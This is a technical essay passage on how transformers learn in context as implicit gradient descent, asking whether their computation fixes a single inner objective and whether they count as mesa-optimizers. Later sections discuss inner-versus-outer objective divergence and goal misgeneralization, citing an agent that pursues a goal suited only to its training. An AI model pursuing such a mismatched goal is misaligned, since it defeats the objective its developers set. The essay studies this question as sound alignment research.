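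Token binding explains both problems. The network binds every neighbouring pair, so besides the useful pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ it also fits pairs in which the previous label predicts the next input. A prompt with $n$ examples contains $n-1$ of these meaningless pairs. Least squares on the same mixture of pairs showed the same early rise. With standard normal inputs and a long prompt, the meaningless pairs shift the least-squares estimate towards $W^*/2$. The prediction is then half the correct value, and its squared error is a quarter of the error from always predicting zero.

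The network still reduces the inner loss that suited its training data, even though half of that loss is now irrelevant to the task. Von Oswald and colleagues improved the results considerably by training one extra separator token and inserting it after each pair, without changing the network's weights. Adding a trained prefix to the prompt helped further with the first few examples.

### When does training find the gradient step?

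The sequence experiments don't show whether training must lead to the one-layer construction. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved that it does in a simplified setting. Their sequences follow $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$ without noise, where $W$ is a diagonal matrix of complex numbers with absolute value 1, so each coordinate rotates at its own speed and keeps its size. They analysed one linear layer trained by gradient flow on the exact expected loss, starting with one scaled identity block in each weight product and zeros elsewhere.

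Their main condition concerns the first token, $x_1$. Take any product of powers of up to four different coordinates in which at least one coordinate appears only to the first power. The average of this product must be zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[x_{1i_1}\,x_{1i_2}^{r_2}\cdots x_{1i_n}^{r_n}\right] = 0,\qquad n\le 4 .$$

The fourth and sixth moments that determine the step size must also be finite and the same for every coordinate. Independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero meet the condition. When the condition holds, the layer converges to one step of gradient descent, starting from zero, on the least-squares loss over past transitions.

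#### A correct gradient step with wrong predictions

This step predicts badly when the first token is normally distributed, however long the sequence is. Zheng and colleagues proved that, with long training sequences, the ratio of the layer's prediction to the correct value averages 1/5. Their simulations gave the same result.

The reason is that a longer sequence brings no new variety in the size of each coordinate. In a long sequence, the layer predicts coordinate $j$ as the correct value multiplied by $\eta x_{1j}^2$, where $\eta$ is the learned step size. To be right, $\eta$ would have to equal $1/x_{1j}^2$, but the first token changes from sequence to sequence and $\eta$ does not. The best compromise minimizes $\mathbb{E}[x^2(1-\eta x^2)^2]$, so for coordinates with variance $\sigma^2$,

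$$\eta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]} = \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2}.$$

Since $x_{1j}^2$ averages $\sigma^2$, the ratio averages 1/5, so a network can run exactly the predicted inner algorithm and still do its task poorly. In ordinary regression, by contrast, each new input is drawn independently, so long contexts all have nearly the same curvature and one step size works for all of them.

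#### Outside the condition

Zheng and colleagues also considered sequences that always start with a vector of ones, which violates the condition. When they prevented training from changing the off-diagonal weights, the layer again learned a gradient step. They proved that without this restriction, the layer does not learn plain gradient descent. In simulations, its weights became dense matrices with strong diagonals, which they interpreted as a preconditioned step.

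They conclude that trained layers generally don't run plain gradient descent outside their condition. However, the theorem covers only the all-ones start, and the condition is sufficient but not shown to be necessary. In simulations with random starting weights, the trained matrices were still diagonal, but each coordinate had its own learning rate. The theorem also doesn't cover the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, which used general orthogonal matrices.

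### Classification

Softmax attention fits regression awkwardly because its weights must add up to one. For one classification loss, this turns out to be exactly what a gradient step needs. Zhang and Cao studied labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, given by the sign of a linear function. Write $z_i = y_ix_i$, so that a coefficient vector $\theta$ classifies example $i$ correctly when $\theta^\top z_i$ is positive. They call the task in-context logistic regression but use the simpler exponential loss,

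$$L(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\theta^\top z_i} .$$

Dividing its gradient by the loss gives

$$\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = -\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{e^{-\theta^\top z_i}}{\sum_m e^{-\theta^\top z_m}}\,z_i .$$

The fractions are softmax weights. One attention head can therefore take a normalized gradient step by adding this weighted average of the $z_i$, times a learning rate, to a token that stores $\theta$. Misclassified examples get the most weight. For two examples with $\theta^\top z_i$ equal to 0 and 2, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12.

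When a linear rule can separate the classes, the loss has no minimum, because increasing the length of any $\theta$ that separates them always reduces the loss. The direction of $\theta$ still converges to that of the classifier with the widest margin between the classes.

For many layers, this result is a construction. Zhang and Cao also proved that a single layer learns it if the training target is the result of one ordinary gradient step and the number of examples is large compared with the square of the dimension. They find it notable that the layer learns normalized gradient descent from a teacher that uses the plain version, but a softmax layer in this format can't avoid the normalization. The learned rate is close to the teacher's rate times $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the inputs. In high dimensions, that factor is about the average loss at the random starting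 vectors used in training, so it roughly cancels the division by the loss, and the layer seems to match its teacher as closely as its architecture allows.

Normalized and plain gradient descent give different results when the layer runs repeatedly, because plain gradient steps shrink as the loss falls. In tests on new input distributions, the repeated layer stayed close to normalized gradient descent and outperformed plain gradient descent. Zhang and Cao also trained looped networks of 5, 10 and 20 layers directly on the true classifier. The 20-layer network's weights had the same block pattern as the construction, but there is no proof yet that this kind of training must produce it.

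### Markov chains

The results for Markov chains concern the best possible weights, and there is less evidence about which weights training finds. In *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave linear-attention networks several sequences of zeros and ones generated with the same transition probabilities. Each token contained a whole sequence, with its last symbol as the label, and the network had to predict the missing last symbol of another sequence.

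For sequences of two symbols, they derived the weights that minimize the expected loss of one layer. The solution has more non-zero entries than in linear regression with zero-mean inputs. For longer sequences, they could find the minimum only by treating products of weights as if each could vary independently. With five input symbols, this gives 105 adjustable numbers, but the layer has only 36 relevant weights to produce them. Weights that produce the ideal numbers may not exist, and finding them is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. This hardness result concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that gradient training will fail on a particular problem.

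For networks with several layers, Ding and colleagues chose a family of weights modelled on the one-layer optimum. They showed that a network with these weights takes preconditioned gradient steps on several objectives at once, reducing a squared loss while increasing several linear functions of the coefficients. This result is also only a construction, so it does not show that training would find such weights.

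### Estimating future rewards

Reinforcement learning supplies a case in which the inner update may have no loss behind it. A common task is to estimate how much reward will follow from each state, using a linear function $w^\top\phi(s)$ of the state's features. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimate after each move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\left(r + \gamma\,w^\top\phi(s') - w^\top\phi(s)\right)\phi(s),$$

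where $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. This resembles a gradient step on a squared error whose target is $r + \gamma w^\top\phi(s')$. But the target also depends on $w$, and the update ignores that dependence. In general, it is not the gradient of any fixed loss.

In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) constructed linear attention layers that each carry out one such update over the whole context. For a single layer, they proved that average training updates keep the weights within the set that implements the method if they are already there. This is weaker than proving that training reaches that set from other starting points. They also trained small networks on many randomly generated problems and found weights that resembled the construction. Such a network would have no inner objective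 to recover, even if researchers could write down its inner learning rule exactly.

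## Does the computation determine a single inner objective?

The inner objective of a regression transformer is analytically known in the sense that a formula for the network's computation matches a formula for gradient steps on the context loss. The weights contain the matrices of the update, but they don't store a loss. The loss has to be inferred from the update, and often more than one loss fits. Temporal-difference learning has the opposite problem, because its update rule has no underlying loss.

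Some of the calculations below come from published papers, which the text names. The rest are elementary, and a reader can check them by hand.

### One step from zero

A one-layer linear network that matches gradient descent predicts $\eta\,m^\top x_q$, where

$$m = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i .$$

The network uses the context only through the vector $m$. The squared error $L$ has gradient $-m$ at zero coefficients, so $\eta m$ is one gradient step on $L$. The correlation loss $-m^\top w$ has the same gradient there, as shown in the earlier comparison of memory rules. A gradient step on this loss raises the average product of label and prediction, but the loss doesn't measure the difference between them.

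If the labels are all $+1$ or $-1$, logistic loss fits as well. Its formula is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \log\left(1+e^{-y_i w^\top x_i}\right),$$

and its gradient at zero is $-m/2$, so a step with twice the learning rate also gives $\eta m$. More generally, suppose a loss averages one term per pair. A step from zero gives a positive multiple of $m$ whenever the slope of each term, at a prediction of zero, is the label times a fixed negative number.

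Absolute error fails this test because its slope depends only on the sign of the label. In the earlier two-example context, with labels 2 and −1 and the query $(1,1)$, a step on absolute error with learning rate 1 gives a prediction of 0, while a step on squared error gives 0.5. A single step therefore rules out some losses but leaves infinitely many possible.

It is not even certain that the computation is a step. The same vector $\eta m$ is the exact minimizer of

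$$-m^\top w + \frac{1}{2\eta}\|w\|^2 ,$$

because the gradient, $-m + w/\eta$, is zero at that point. On this description, the layer solves a different problem completely instead of taking one small step towards solving regression.

Penalized correlation also appears in the theory of linear attention. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MESANET*, start from the loss $-v^\top\Phi k$ for the newest key $k$ and value $v$. This is the energy function of a Hopfield network, a classical model of associative memory. They add a penalty of $\frac{1-\gamma}{2\beta}$ times the sum of the squared entries of $\Phi$, and a gradient step with learning rate $\beta$ then gives

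$$\Phi \leftarrow \gamma\,\Phi + \beta\,v k^\top .$$

This is linear attention with forgetting, where $\gamma$ sets how much of the old memory the layer keeps. When $\gamma = 1$, the penalty vanishes and the layer only adds to its memory. When $\gamma = 0$, the layer discards the old memory and the step reaches the minimum exactly. The MesaNet paper derives the rule as a gradient step, and the exact-minimizer description follows from setting the gradient to zero.

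Any gradient step can also be described as an exact minimization, because the point $w_0 - \eta\nabla L(w_0)$ minimizes the linear approximation of $L$ at $w_0$ plus $\frac{1}{2\eta}\|w-w_0\|^2$. The MesaNet paper also describes Longhorn, a layer whose designers derived its update by exactly minimizing the squared error on the newest pair plus a penalty for moving away from the old memory. When the key has length 1 and the two terms have equal weight, this update equals a delta-rule step of size ½.

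### Three steps

Losses that share a gradient at zero usually have different gradients elsewhere, so further steps can separate them. In the two-example context, $m = (1,-0.5)$ and the second-moment matrix $S = \frac1N\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ is half the identity. With learning rate 1, the updates are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{squared error:}\quad & w \leftarrow w + m - Sw,\\
\text{correlation:}\quad & w \leftarrow w + m,\\
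\text{penalized correlation:}\quad & w \leftarrow w + m - w = m .
\end{aligned}$$

The predictions for the query are then:

| Steps | Squared error | Correlation | Penalized correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Limit | 1 | grows without bound | 0.5 |

The correct answer is 1. Correlation passes through it at the second step and keeps going.

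The repeated-layer experiment does not settle whether the computation determines a single inner objective. The trained layer kept pace with gradient descent on squared error, but von Oswald and colleagues had trained it for a single application. All three columns have the same first row, so the training loss did not favor any of them.

The same weights can produce all three columns. A standard transformer layer updates every token, so the context labels change together with the query's label entry, and repeating the layer gives the squared-error column. If the experimenter restores the original context labels before each application, the query's entry grows by the same amount every time, as in the correlation column. If the experimenter also resets the query's entry, the prediction is 0.5 every time.

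The updates to the context labels are correct mainly because all tokens share the same weights. Training shapes how the layer changes the label entry of a token $(x_q, 0)$. A context token $(x_j, y_j)$ passes through the same matrices, so its label receives the same change, evaluated at $x_j$. The layer could also add terms that depend on $y_j$, or alter the inputs, but the weights for those effects don't affect a one-layer network's prediction, so they stay near their small starting values.

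The direction of the repeated steps depends on the experimenters' choice to flip the sign of the query's label entry at the end. Without the flip, a single layer could reach the same training loss with the sign of $P$ reversed. One pass would still predict 0.5, but the context labels would grow from 2 and −1 to 3 and −1.5. The predictions over three passes would be 0.5, 1.25 and 2.375, which is gradient ascent on the squared error. The experiment is good evidence that the whole layer matches the construction, but it doesn't show that training selected squared error over correlation.

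Networks trained with two or more layers provide better evidence, because their training loss depends on what the first layer does to the context labels. Two plain correlation steps from zero only give a larger multiple of $m$, which one layer with a higher learning rate could also produce. The trained two-layer networks did better than two steps of gradient descent on squared error, so they can't be taking plain correlation steps.

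### When the update does determine the loss

Under some conditions, only one loss fits. Suppose an observer knows the update from every starting vector $w$, in several contexts, and suppose it has the form

$$w \leftarrow w - A\,\nabla L_c(w),$$

where $L_c$ is the squared error for context $c$ and $A$ is an invertible matrix that stays the same in every context. The gradient is $S_c w - m_c$, where $S_c$ and $m_c$ are the values of $S$ and $m$ for that context.

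Now suppose that someone else explains the same updates with different losses $K_c$ and a different fixed matrix $A'$. Since the two descriptions must agree for every $w$,

$$\nabla K_c(w) = B\,(S_c w - m_c),\qquad B = A'^{-1}A .$$

The right-hand side is linear in $w$, so $K_c$ must be quadratic. This already excludes logistic loss. The second derivatives of $K_c$ form the matrix $BS_c$, and a matrix of second derivatives is always symmetric. So $BS_c$ has to be symmetric in every context, and three well-chosen contexts leave almost no freedom in $B$:

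- If $S_c$ is the identity, $B$ itself must be symmetric. From here on, $BS_c$ is symmetric only if $BS_c = S_cB$.
- If $S_c$ is diagonal with entries $s_1,\dots,s_d$ that all differ, this condition becomes $b_{ij}(s_j - s_i) = 0$. Every off-diagonal entry of $B$ must therefore be zero.
- If $S_c$ has no zeros off the diagonal (the identity plus a matrix of ones is an example), the condition becomes $(b_{ii}-b_{jj})\,s_{ij} = 0$. All the diagonal entries of $B$ must therefore be equal.

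So $B$ is a multiple of the identity, and each $K_c$ equals $L_c$ times one common factor, plus a constant that may differ between contexts. The factor is positive if $A$ and $A'$ must both turn gradients into downhill steps. We can't determine the factor from the updates, because doubling the loss and halving the matrix leaves them unchanged. The proof doesn't need $A$ to be symmetric, so it also covers the rotating preconditioner that Ott found in looped networks.

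A single context does not determine the inner objective. In the two-example context, $S$ is half the identity, so $BS$ is symmetric for every symmetric $B$. Any quadratic bowl with its minimum at $(2,-1)$ then explains the updates, given a suitable $A'$. The updates determine which coefficients are best but not how the loss compares two wrong answers.

It is also hard to know the update from every starting vector, because a one-layer network has no place to store $w$. To start it from a different vector, an experimenter must decide how to write $w$ into the tokens. If they subtract $w^\top x_i$ from each context label, the layer behaves as if it were reducing squared error, but if they change only the query's entry, it behaves as if it were raising correlation. The proof applies most naturally to networks with several layers that update only the labels, because the earlier layers set the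 starting point for the later ones and each layer has a fixed preconditioner.

### Preconditioners that depend on the context

The proof fails if the preconditioner can change with the context. When $S$ is invertible, the least-squares solution is $w_{\text{LS}} = S^{-1}m$, and an ordinary gradient step on squared error changes the coefficients by

$$-\eta\,(Sw - m) = -\eta S\,(w - w_{\text{LS}}).$$

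The gradient of $\frac12\|w-w_{\text{LS}}\|^2$, half the squared distance to the least-squares solution, is $w - w_{\text{LS}}$. The same update is therefore also a gradient step on this function, with preconditioner $\eta S$.

This alternative loss is natural because, with noiseless labels and standard normal queries, $\|w-w_{\text{LS}}\|^2$ is the expected squared error on a new query. The update can therefore count as descent on either the context loss or the outer loss for that prompt, although the two losses can rank the same errors differently. Suppose $S$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.25. An error of 0.6 in the first coefficient has a context loss of 0.18, while an error of 1 in the second has a lower context loss of 0.125. Half the squared distance is 0.18 for the first error and 0.5 for the second, so by this measure the second error is worse.

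A more general result covers losses that have little to do with the task. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, take an update $u$ and the negative gradient $p$ of any chosen loss. If the update points downhill on that loss, so that $p^\top u > 0$, they construct the matrix

$$M = \frac{pp^\top}{p^\top u} + \sum_i v_iv_i^\top ,$$

where the vectors $v_i$ span the directions perpendicular to $u$. This matrix is symmetric and positive definite, and $Mu = p$. The update is then $M^{-1}p$, a preconditioned gradient step on the chosen loss. Shoji and colleagues include in-context learning in their framework by treating a network's layers as successive moments in time. For steps of finite size, a lower loss guarantees such a description if the loss is convex or the steps are small enough.

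The freedom this gives is easy to see in the two-example context. Choose the wrong coefficients $(3,1)$, which predict 4 for the query, and take half the squared distance from them as the loss. At zero, its negative gradient is $(3,1)$, and

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is positive definite, and the result is exactly the squared-error step. Every later step also brings the coefficients closer to $(3,1)$, even though they converge to $(2,-1)$. The wrong description, descent on the distance to $(3,1)$, therefore fits the whole path from zero if the preconditioner can change at each step. It fails for other starting points. A run that began at $(3,1)$ would move away from it, which descent on that distance could not do.

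An observer might prefer the loss that needs the least extreme preconditioner. Shoji and colleagues calculate that the smallest possible condition number is

$$\frac{1+|\sin\psi|}{1-|\sin\psi|},$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the update and the negative gradient. For the false target $(3,1)$, the angle at the first step is 45° and the condition number is about 5.8. For squared error it is 1.

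The preference for mild preconditioners could also favour the wrong loss, because a good regression method may need an uneven preconditioner. In an earlier example with input variances of 1 and 0.25, the trained layer multiplied the gradient of the context loss by about 0.82 in one direction and 2.5 in the other. In a long test context, the same update is also a gradient step on the squared distance from the least-squares solution, with multipliers of about 0.82 and 0.62. These multipliers are more even, so the preference would select the squared distance over the context loss as the inner objective.

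Trained networks do use context-dependent preconditioners. In GD++, the second layer works with transformed inputs, which has the same effect on the coefficients as multiplying the original gradient by a multiple of $(I-\gamma XX^\top)^2$. Plain gradient descent can be redescribed in a similar way. Two squared-error steps from zero give

$$\eta\,(2I - \eta S)\,m ,$$

which is also a single correlation step with a context-dependent preconditioner.

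Newton's method removes even more information about the loss. A Newton step multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the second-derivative matrix $H$. For a strictly convex quadratic with its minimum at $w^\circ$, the result is

$$w - H^{-1}H\,(w - w^\circ) = w^\circ .$$

The matrix $H$ cancels, so every such quadratic with the same minimum gives the same step. The deep softmax networks that seem to use a second-order method are close to this case. We can recover the least-squares solution from their final predictions, but not the loss they used to reach it. We may learn more from their earlier layers, because the intermediate estimates in an iterative Newton method still depend on $S$. A network's output therefore becomes less informative about the loss as the network gets better at solving the problem.

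### A comparison with inverse reinforcement learning

A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer watches an agent's behaviour and tries to infer the reward function it is maximizing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified degeneracy as a key issue, since many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because it makes every behaviour optimal. They suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from worse alternatives.

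More varied observations can reduce the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed this for agents with entropy regularization, an added incentive to keep their actions random. An observer can recover such an agent's reward up to a constant after seeing it act on that reward with two different discount rates or in sufficiently different environments. The three contexts in the proof above reduce the ambiguity in the same way. Regression updates are better evidence than optimal behaviour in one respect, because a constant loss produces no update, so any update rules it out.

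### Ridge regression as inference

Even when everyone agrees that a network's predictions are those of ridge regression, they can describe the computation without mentioning minimization. Take the earlier case of normal coefficients and normal label noise, where the best ridge penalty is $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of $w$ after seeing the context is proportional to

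$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left[L_{\text{in}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2\right]\right).$$

The bracketed expression is the ridge objective, so the ridge solution is the most probable coefficient vector. The posterior is normal, and the mean of a normal distribution is its most probable point, so the ridge solution is also the posterior mean, which is the average of all possible coefficient vectors weighted by their probability given the context.

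The average can be calculated without evaluating a loss. In the earlier context of $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, with prior and noise variances of 1, the estimate of the slope starts at 0 with variance 1. After the first pair it is 1 with variance ½, and after the second it is 5/3 with variance 1/6. For the query 3, this gives a prediction of 5, the same as ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$.

Looking inside the network may not settle which of the two descriptions is right. The closed-form construction of Akyürek and colleagues updates a matrix inverse after each pair. That inverse, multiplied by $\sigma^2$, is the posterior covariance matrix, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. A probe that found the inverse would therefore support both descriptions. They differ in how they interpret $\lambda$, which is a preference for small coefficients if it belongs to an objective,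 but an assumption about how large the coefficients usually are and how noisy the labels are if it belongs to an inference.

The two accounts give different predictions when the distributions are not normal. Suppose a network has memorized the slopes 1 and 3 and sees the single pair $(1, 2.1)$, with a noise variance of 0.25. Slope 3 has the lower context loss, but the posterior mean is about 2.38. The networks that Raventós and colleagues trained on a few tasks predicted with such averages rather than choosing the stored vector that fitted best. The posterior mean minimizes the expected squared error on the query given the context, which is how Akyürek and colleagues derive it. But that loss is the outer objective for a single prompt, so a network can minimize it by averaging, without searching for a minimum of the context loss.

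## Is a network with a fixed gradient step really an optimizer?

People who agree that a regression transformer reduces squared error can still disagree about whether it is an optimizer. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald and colleagues call their trained networks mesa-optimizers, meaning that they fit models by gradient descent in the forward pass. When the preprint appeared in 2022, readers on the Alignment Forum argued about whether that was enough to make them optimizers.

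### The forum dispute

The forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* quotes two reactions to the paper. One commenter, davidad, called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another, nostalgebraist, considered the word "optimizer" vacuous here, because you can describe any program as optimizing something if you pick a function that is highest when the program does what it already does.

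In the same comment, nostalgebraist distinguished programs that take a function and work out its derivative from programs that compute one fixed formula that happens to be the derivative of some function. The transformers belong to the second kind, since their formula matches the gradient of squared error and can't be switched to the gradient of absolute error. On this view, the networks implement "gradient descent on squared error" as a single fixed procedure, rather than applying a general method of gradient descent to squared error.

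In a separate argument about danger, one participant in the thread said that most of the worry about mesa-optimizers concerns systems that evaluate the real-world consequences of their outputs, which these networks don't do. Someone replied that the 2019 definition has no such condition, and that if optimizers had to seek power, the gradient descent that trains neural networks wouldn't be an optimizer either.

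The reply is right about the definition, which Hubinger and colleagues apply to ordinary learning algorithms. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that they based it on internal structure because he wanted to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer. That question is hard to answer without knowing what an optimizer looks like inside.

### Does the network represent its loss?

The 2019 definition requires the objective to be explicitly represented within the system, and nostalgebraist's objection depends on that phrase. A linear attention layer never computes the context loss. After each layer, the label entries contain the remaining errors, which are enough to calculate the loss, but no part of the layer squares and sums them.

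The gradient descent that trains networks doesn't need the value of the loss either, only its slope. A training program does usually contain a formula for the loss, from which software derives the gradient, and a programmer can replace that formula with another. This is a real difference from the transformers, but it would be an odd test of what counts as an optimizer. If a programmer derived the gradient of squared error by hand, typed in the update rule and deleted the loss, the program would produce the same coefficients at every step, but under that test it would no longer be an optimizer.

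On the literal wording, nostalgebraist has the better case, though Hubinger and colleagues themselves considered the word "optimizer" imprecise.

Other regression networks come closer to representing a loss. The linear-attention networks that adapt to noise multiply their labels by a factor that contains $\sum_i y_i^2$. At the first layer, this sum is $2N$ times the loss of zero coefficients, but the networks use it to adjust for noise, not to compare candidates. The formula that matched the networks of Raventós and colleagues does compare candidates, because it weights each stored coefficient vector by its context loss. A network that ran this formula would arguably fit the 2019 wording better than one that takes gradient steps. However, Raventós and colleagues compared only predictions, so we don't know whether their networks ran the formula.

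### What would count as retargeting?

*What's General-Purpose Search* calls a search process retargetable if it can be given any goal from a fairly wide class. The forum post's author thought this a sensible requirement for an optimizer, but was unsure how to apply it to the regression paper's network. Would it be enough if a prompt, or an edit to a parameter, could switch the network between losses? And how much of a circuit can someone change before it becomes a new circuit?

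#### Changing the labels

In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, von Oswald suggested that next-token prediction produces a gradient-based mesa-optimizer that people can "repurpose" for other things, such as in-context learning. New labels give a regression transformer a new problem by changing the constants $y_i$ in its loss, $(w^\top x_i - y_i)^2$. This moves the minimum, but the loss is still the squared error.

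Suppose three pairs all have the input 1, and their labels are 0, 0 and 6. The coefficient that minimizes squared error is 2 (the mean), the one that minimizes absolute error is 0 (the median), and the one that minimizes the largest error is 3 (the midpoint). Changing the labels can change all three coefficients, but a network that computes the mean will still compute the mean. To get the median from it, an experimenter would have to work out the median first and write it into the labels.

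Changing the data can sometimes have the same effect as changing the form of the objective. If the experimenter replaces each label with its sign, one layer starting from zero takes an exact gradient step on absolute error. This works only for the first step. In the two-pair example, the new labels are 1 and −1, and repeated layers approach the coefficients $(1,-1)$, whereas repeated steps on absolute error with the original labels reach $(2,-1)$.

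An experimenter can turn the summed squared error into the ridge objective by adding one pair for each coefficient, with label 0 and an input that is $\sqrt\lambda$ in that coefficient's position and zero elsewhere. Together these pairs add $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss. The right pairs can produce any bowl-shaped quadratic loss, so a network with several layers is retargetable within that class, as long as its step size suits the loss. People can reasonably disagree about whether the class is wide enough for the network to count as an optimizer, since any coefficients can be made the best ones but the loss must be quadratic.

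#### Switching losses or editing a parameter

A prompt that switched the network from squared to absolute error would change the form of the loss. But the network could make this switch with two hard-wired gradient steps and a selector, and it would then be no more general than two separate networks.

Reversing the sign of the learning rate $\eta$ in the weights makes the layer increase the loss it used to reduce. But no edit to the weights will make a linear attention layer take steps on absolute error for arbitrary labels. The layer's output is a cubic polynomial in the token entries, and the first step on squared error fits because each of its terms, $y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q)$, is cubic. For absolute error, the sign of $y_i$ replaces $y_i$, and the sign function is not a polynomial. For the fourth power of the error, $y_i^3$ replaces $y_i$, which makes the term fifth-degree. The architecture,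 as well as the weights, therefore restricts which losses the layer can take steps on. The exponential-loss steps that Zhang and Cao studied likewise depend on softmax.

The squared-error description is informative even though the gradient step is hard-wired. Squared error is a formula that someone can write down before seeing the network, and gradient steps on it matched the trained layer on rescaled inputs and over 50 repeated applications. A vacuous objective is defined by whatever the system does, like the bottle cap's objective of behaving like a bottle cap in Hubinger and colleagues' example, so nobody could use it to predict anything new. The squared-error description may still be ambiguous, because other losses may explain some of the same behaviour.

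### Does gradient descent count as search?

The 2019 definition also requires a search through possible outputs, plans or something similar. If training counts as a search through possible weights, then taking several gradient steps through possible coefficients counts as a search too. The word "search" barely fits a one-layer network, which starts from the zero vector, calculates one other vector and stops.

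Squared error is also convex, so it has no false minima for gradient descent to get stuck in. With a fixed learning rate, the coefficients after $k$ steps from zero are

$$w_k = \eta\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}(I-\eta S)^j\,m ,$$

where $S$ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs and $m$ is the average of $y_ix_i$. A network could calculate this sum directly, and the closed-form constructions go straight to the minimum. If only the step-by-step method counts as search, a network that solves the problem exactly is less of an optimizer than one that gets partway there. Hubinger and colleagues were themselves unsure how much search matters. They assume that it leads to coherent objectives, but add in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

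In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and continues to do so even if disturbed on the way. This definition requires neither search nor a represented objective, so a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl qualifies. A one-layer network hardly qualifies, because it has no later steps in which to recover from a disturbance.

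With more layers, the answer depends on what an experimenter disturbs. In the two-pair example with learning rate 1, the prediction for the query $(1,1)$ approaches 1. Suppose that after the first layer the experimenter shifts the implicit weights by subtracting the same linear function of the input from every label entry, including the query's. Each later layer halves the error, so the disturbance fades. If the experimenter instead adds 1 to the query's label entry alone, the prediction approaches 0, because the later layers' updates depend only on the context labels and the inputs and so never correct the change. If the experimenter adds 1 to the first context label, later layers fit the changed label and the prediction approaches 2. The implicit weights therefore behave like an optimizing system in Flint's sense, but the activations that encode them don't recover from every disturbance.

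*Clarifying mesa-optimization* considers it "not meaningful" to ask whether transformers truly do mesa-optimization, and focuses on the kind that could lead to harm. Regression transformers are clearly not of that kind. But as a participant in the forum thread noted, they weaken the argument that training is unlikely to find an internal optimization algorithm because such an algorithm would be inefficient or hard to learn. They weaken it only somewhat, because *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a part of the 2019 paper also posted on the forum, expected that producing a mesa-optimizer in a system of the time would take an artificial setup designed for the purpose, and training on regression prompts is close to that.

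### When fitting the context stops helping

We can compare the networks' inner and outer objectives directly, whether or not we call the networks optimizers. Training rewards only the query prediction, so the network learns to fit the context only as far as that improves the prediction. When there are few examples, the best step size differs between the two objectives, even without noise.

For one step from zero with noiseless labels and standard normal coefficients, the expected context loss is

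$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{tr}S - 2\eta\operatorname{tr}S^2 + \eta^2\operatorname{tr}S^3\right].$$

With ten context pairs and ten-dimensional standard normal inputs, the context loss is smallest at $\eta = 2.1/5.64$, or about 0.37. Training instead finds the best rate for the query, which is 10/21, or about 0.48. At that rate the context loss is about 28% above its minimum. The context loss gives the most weight to errors in the directions where the context inputs vary most, and a large step overshoots in those directions first. A new query is equally likely to point in any direction, so the best step for it is larger.

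Noisy labels can set the objectives directly against each other. Suppose there are four pairs in four dimensions, with inputs chosen so that $S$ is the identity. The true coefficients have variance 1 and the noise has variance 4, so each least-squares coefficient is off by an error of variance 1. Gradient descent from zero with a learning rate of ½ then gives these average values per dimension:

| Steps | Context loss above its minimum | Squared error on the query (without noise) |
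|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 |

After the first step, every further reduction in context loss makes the query prediction worse. Least squares ends up no better than predicting zero.

Adding a ridge penalty to the inner objective brings it back into agreement with the training objective, but only at the noise level used in training. In this example, the right penalty halves the least-squares coefficients. If a network kept that penalty when the labels were clean, it would minimize its inner objective perfectly and still have a squared error of 0.25 per dimension, while least squares would have no error. This would be a mild version of the failure in the mazes with red doors, where an agent competently pursues a goal that suited only its training.

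### Why rescaled inputs are a different problem

The one-layer network fails on wider inputs for a different reason than the agent that learned to reach red objects, though the two failures may look similar. That agent is still good at reaching red objects in a new maze. Hubinger and colleagues expect mesa-optimizers to keep doing well on their own objective when the data change, even if they do badly on the base objective. A network with the agent's problem would still fit the context well and go wrong only on the query.

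The regression network does badly on both the context loss and the query error when its inputs are doubled. Suppose $S$ is the identity and the learned step size is 1, so one step gives the right coefficients, $w^*$. Doubling the inputs turns $S$ into $4I$, and the same step now gives $4w^*$. Both errors are then nine times what they would be with zero coefficients. Dividing the step size by four brings both to zero. The step was in the right direction but four times too long, which explains the failure without supposing that the network had a different goal.

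None of the regression networks described so far shows a harmful divergence between its inner and outer objectives, and the setup makes one unlikely. The networks only output predictions and take no actions. Training on fresh problems also penalizes any way of fitting the context that predicts the query badly.

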